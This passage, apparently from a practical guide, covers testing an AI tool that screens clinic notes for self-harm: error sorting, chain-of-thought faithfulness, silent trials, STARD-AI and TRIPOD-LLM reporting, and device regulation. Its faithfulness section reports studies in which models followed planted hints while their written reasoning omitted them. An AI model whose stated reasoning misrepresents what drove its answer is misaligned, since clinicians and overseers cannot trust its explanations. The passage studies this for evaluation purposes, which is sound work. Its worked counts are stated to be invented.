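After weighting, the tool's false alarm rate is 5.2%, within the 10% limit. The unweighted rate is above the limit because the search selected notes that are unusually easy to mistake for cases. But in practice, fewer than half of the flagged notes would be true cases, compared with 70% in the test sample.

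The three unmatched cases strongly affect the weighted sensitivity. If the tool had found two of them instead of one, the estimate would be 2.4 points higher. The formula for 312 cases assumes that every case counts equally, so a team that relies on weighted results needs a larger sample, preferably with more unmatched notes.

### Find out why the answers were wrong

In this example, which uses invented counts, the model missed 54 of the 312 cases with thinking set to high. The team can sort these errors by running four checks in the order shown.

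| Type of error | Check | Result that identifies it | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid answer | Look for exactly one permitted label in the saved output | There is none, or more than one | 12 |
| Disputed label | Two other clinicians label the note without seeing earlier answers | They disagree with each other or with the reference label | 6 |
| Shifted threshold | Adjust the threshold until both settings have the same false positive rate | The label becomes correct | 19 |
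| Unsupported inference | Cut the reasoning just before a claim that the note doesn't support, and collect several answers | The answer is usually correct before the claim and wrong after it | 10 |
| Unexplained | | None of the above | 7 |

The team fixes format errors first because an unreadable answer gives no information about the threshold. For these 12 notes, it can raise the token limit or restrict the final answer to "yes" or "no". If the model then classified ten of them correctly, sensitivity would rise from 82.7% to 85.9%. That would close two-thirds of the gap between thinking on and thinking off, so most of the apparent harm from reasoning would be due to the settings.

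The clinicians who review disputed labels should also see an equal number of notes where the model's answer matched the label, mixed in at random. If they reviewed only the mismatches, every correction would raise the model's score, and wrong labels that matched its answers would go uncorrected.

The threshold check works best on the whole test set. If the model finds as many cases with thinking high as with thinking off once both settings have the same false positive rate, its threshold with thinking high was too strict. If it still finds fewer, it discriminates less well at that rate with thinking high. When a model gives only labels, the team can instead use d′ to compare discrimination, though this is less reliable.

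An unsupported inference can cause a miss as well as a false alarm. Suppose a note says that a patient "took 12 paracetamol after a row with her partner, regrets it", and the model answers "no". If its reasoning includes "she was probably treating a headache", that claim may have led to the answer. A clear rule in the prompt might prevent this, and the team can test the rule on the tuning notes.

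Some errors will fit two categories, so the counts depend on the order of the checks. This makes the sorting more useful for choosing what to fix than for estimating how much each problem contributes.

### What the reasoning text can establish

The check for unsupported inferences cuts the reasoning to test whether a false claim there caused the answer. Finding the claim doesn't prove that it did, because a model's written reasoning can differ from the process that produced its answer.

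In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set four conditions for a faithful explanation. Its steps must affect the answer, the answer must depend on them, the explanation must include every important cause, and the reasoning should be sound. They cite a study in which researchers put a suggested answer in the prompt. Models often adopted it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the suggestion only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

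Medical questions give similar results. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 examination questions. When the researchers added a hint pointing to a wrong option, the models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of these tests, and the other two almost never did. Clinic notes can contain similar cues, such as a receptionist's "?self-harm", and the team can check their influence by deleting them and running the note again.

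Afolabi and colleagues also blanked out one step of each explanation at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer. This suggests that most individual steps were unnecessary, although a model can often reconstruct a missing step from the question. The visible explanations may also omit reasoning that the companies hide.

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) changed details in the questions. When they replaced "acute mountain sickness" with "chronic mountain sickness" in one question, Llama 3.1 8B still reasoned about the acute form and gave the same answer. Across 11 open models, the reasoning did not mention the changed detail and the answer stayed the same in 72.9% of such tests. The rate was 51% for a small version of DeepSeek-R1 and 80% for HuatuoGPT-o1, both reasoning models.

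That figure may overstate the problem. Two clinicians judged that the original answer was still defensible in 98.5% of a sample of changed questions, so keeping it was usually reasonable. A model may also reasonably not mention a patient's changed age if age doesn't matter. The 11 models were small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and most dated from 2023 or 2024, so larger reasoning models might do better.

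This test is clearer on a screening task, because a small edit can reverse the correct label. The team could take 50 notes and change "intentional OD 2019" to "intentional OD today", or "denies self-harm" to "reports self-harm". If the model gives the same answer after the edit, it has missed decisive evidence, regardless of the reasoning it gives.

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) describes another test for clinical models, which removes text and checks whether the answer changes. If a model cites a phrase but gives the same answer without it, the phrase wasn't necessary for that answer. A single deletion doesn't prove that the phrase had no influence, though, because the note may contain other evidence of self-harm.

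Researchers disagree about how to interpret reasoning that leaves out a hint. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that such reasoning can still be faithful, because any short account of a large computation is incomplete. Letting models generate more text raised the rate at which they mentioned hints to as much as 90% in some settings. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can exaggerate the problem but consider the remaining unfaithfulness dangerous. On either view, the clinics can't rule out a cue's influence just because the reasoning doesn't mention it.

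A model's reasoning may also be less faithful when the task is easy. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to solve the problem, but that models can also keep reasoning long after settling on an answer. A model often doesn't need a long chain to spot one phrase in a note, so its reasoning may be an especially poor guide to its decision in this kind of screening. No experiment in these papers tests that directly. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) identifies Afolabi and colleagues' study as the closest existing clinical test, but that study used only multiple-choice questions. The review recommends testing faithfulness through separate experiments instead of scoring it from the text alone.

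Reading the reasoning is useful for finding statements that contradict the note, signs that the model misunderstood the labelling rule, and claims worth testing by cutting or editing. Reasoning that looks sensible doesn't show that the model used the evidence it describes. A short quotation from the note beside each flag would probably help nurses more than the reasoning, because they can check it in seconds.

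### Run a silent trial and retest after changes

The test set comes from past notes, and live notes may differ. In a silent trial, the tool classifies new notes as they arrive, but staff don't see its answers, so care continues as usual. Four weeks would cover about 8,000 notes and 400 cases. The team can check whether the clinics' computers handle the load, whether the nurse could keep up with the flags and whether the valid-answer rate doesn't drop.

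To measure sensitivity, clinicians also have to label notes that the tool didn't flag. At the weighted rates in the example, the tool would leave about 7,270 notes unflagged, including 64 missed cases. A random sample of 500 unflagged notes would contain about four missed cases. With so few, the estimate of sensitivity could fall anywhere between roughly 70% and 95%. The team should therefore also label unflagged notes that a keyword search or another model picks out, and weight the results to account for how the notes were selected.

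The clinicians who label these notes may find an at-risk patient whom staff have overlooked. The team needs a way to alert the patient's clinic at once, even though this means the trial is no longer completely silent.

The clinics should retest the tool after any change to the model, thinking setting, prompt, token limit or answer-reading program, and after major changes to their note templates. If they save every output from the original test, they can compare old and new answers on the same notes even after the vendor withdraws the old model. Repeated use turns a test set into a tuning set, because the team keeps the changes that happen to score well on it. Adding newly labelled notes at each major update reduces this problem.

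### Reporting standards and regulation

Two guidelines describe what researchers should report about such a test. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds 18 new or modified items to an older guideline for diagnostic studies. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) has 19 main items and 50 subitems, and its developers plan to keep updating it.

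| Part of the test | What STARD-AI covers | What TRIPOD-LLM covers |
|---|---|---|
| Model and settings | Enough detail to repeat the test | Version, generation settings, consistency of outputs and date of use for closed models |
| Threshold | Whether researchers chose it in advance | How they chose it |
| Labels | Who labelled the data, and whether they saw the model's results | Guidelines, number of labellers and their agreement |
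| Prompt development | No separate item | How researchers designed the prompts and which data they used |
| Unclear answers | How researchers handled indeterminate results | Form of the output before and after processing |
| Sample | Planned size and match to the intended population | Number of patients and outcomes in each analysis |
| Updates | No separate item | Results after any update |

Both guidelines cover what researchers should disclose. Neither sets a minimum sensitivity or recommends comparing thinking settings. A checklist also can't guarantee complete reporting. One research team left the entries for sample size and error analysis blank in its copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*.

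Medical-device law can impose binding requirements, depending on what the maker intends the tool to do. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, as adopted in 2017, assigns class IIa or higher to software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment, so an outside body must generally assess it before sale. In the United States, the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act excludes some decision-support software from its definition of a device. One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations. The evidence on faithfulness suggests that a model's reasoning text is a weak basis for such a review, and that a quotation from the note would be easier to check.

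The US act also lets regulators approve a plan for specified future changes to a device. If a tool is built on a model that its vendor updates often, the plan could state which changes require a retest and what results the new version must achieve.
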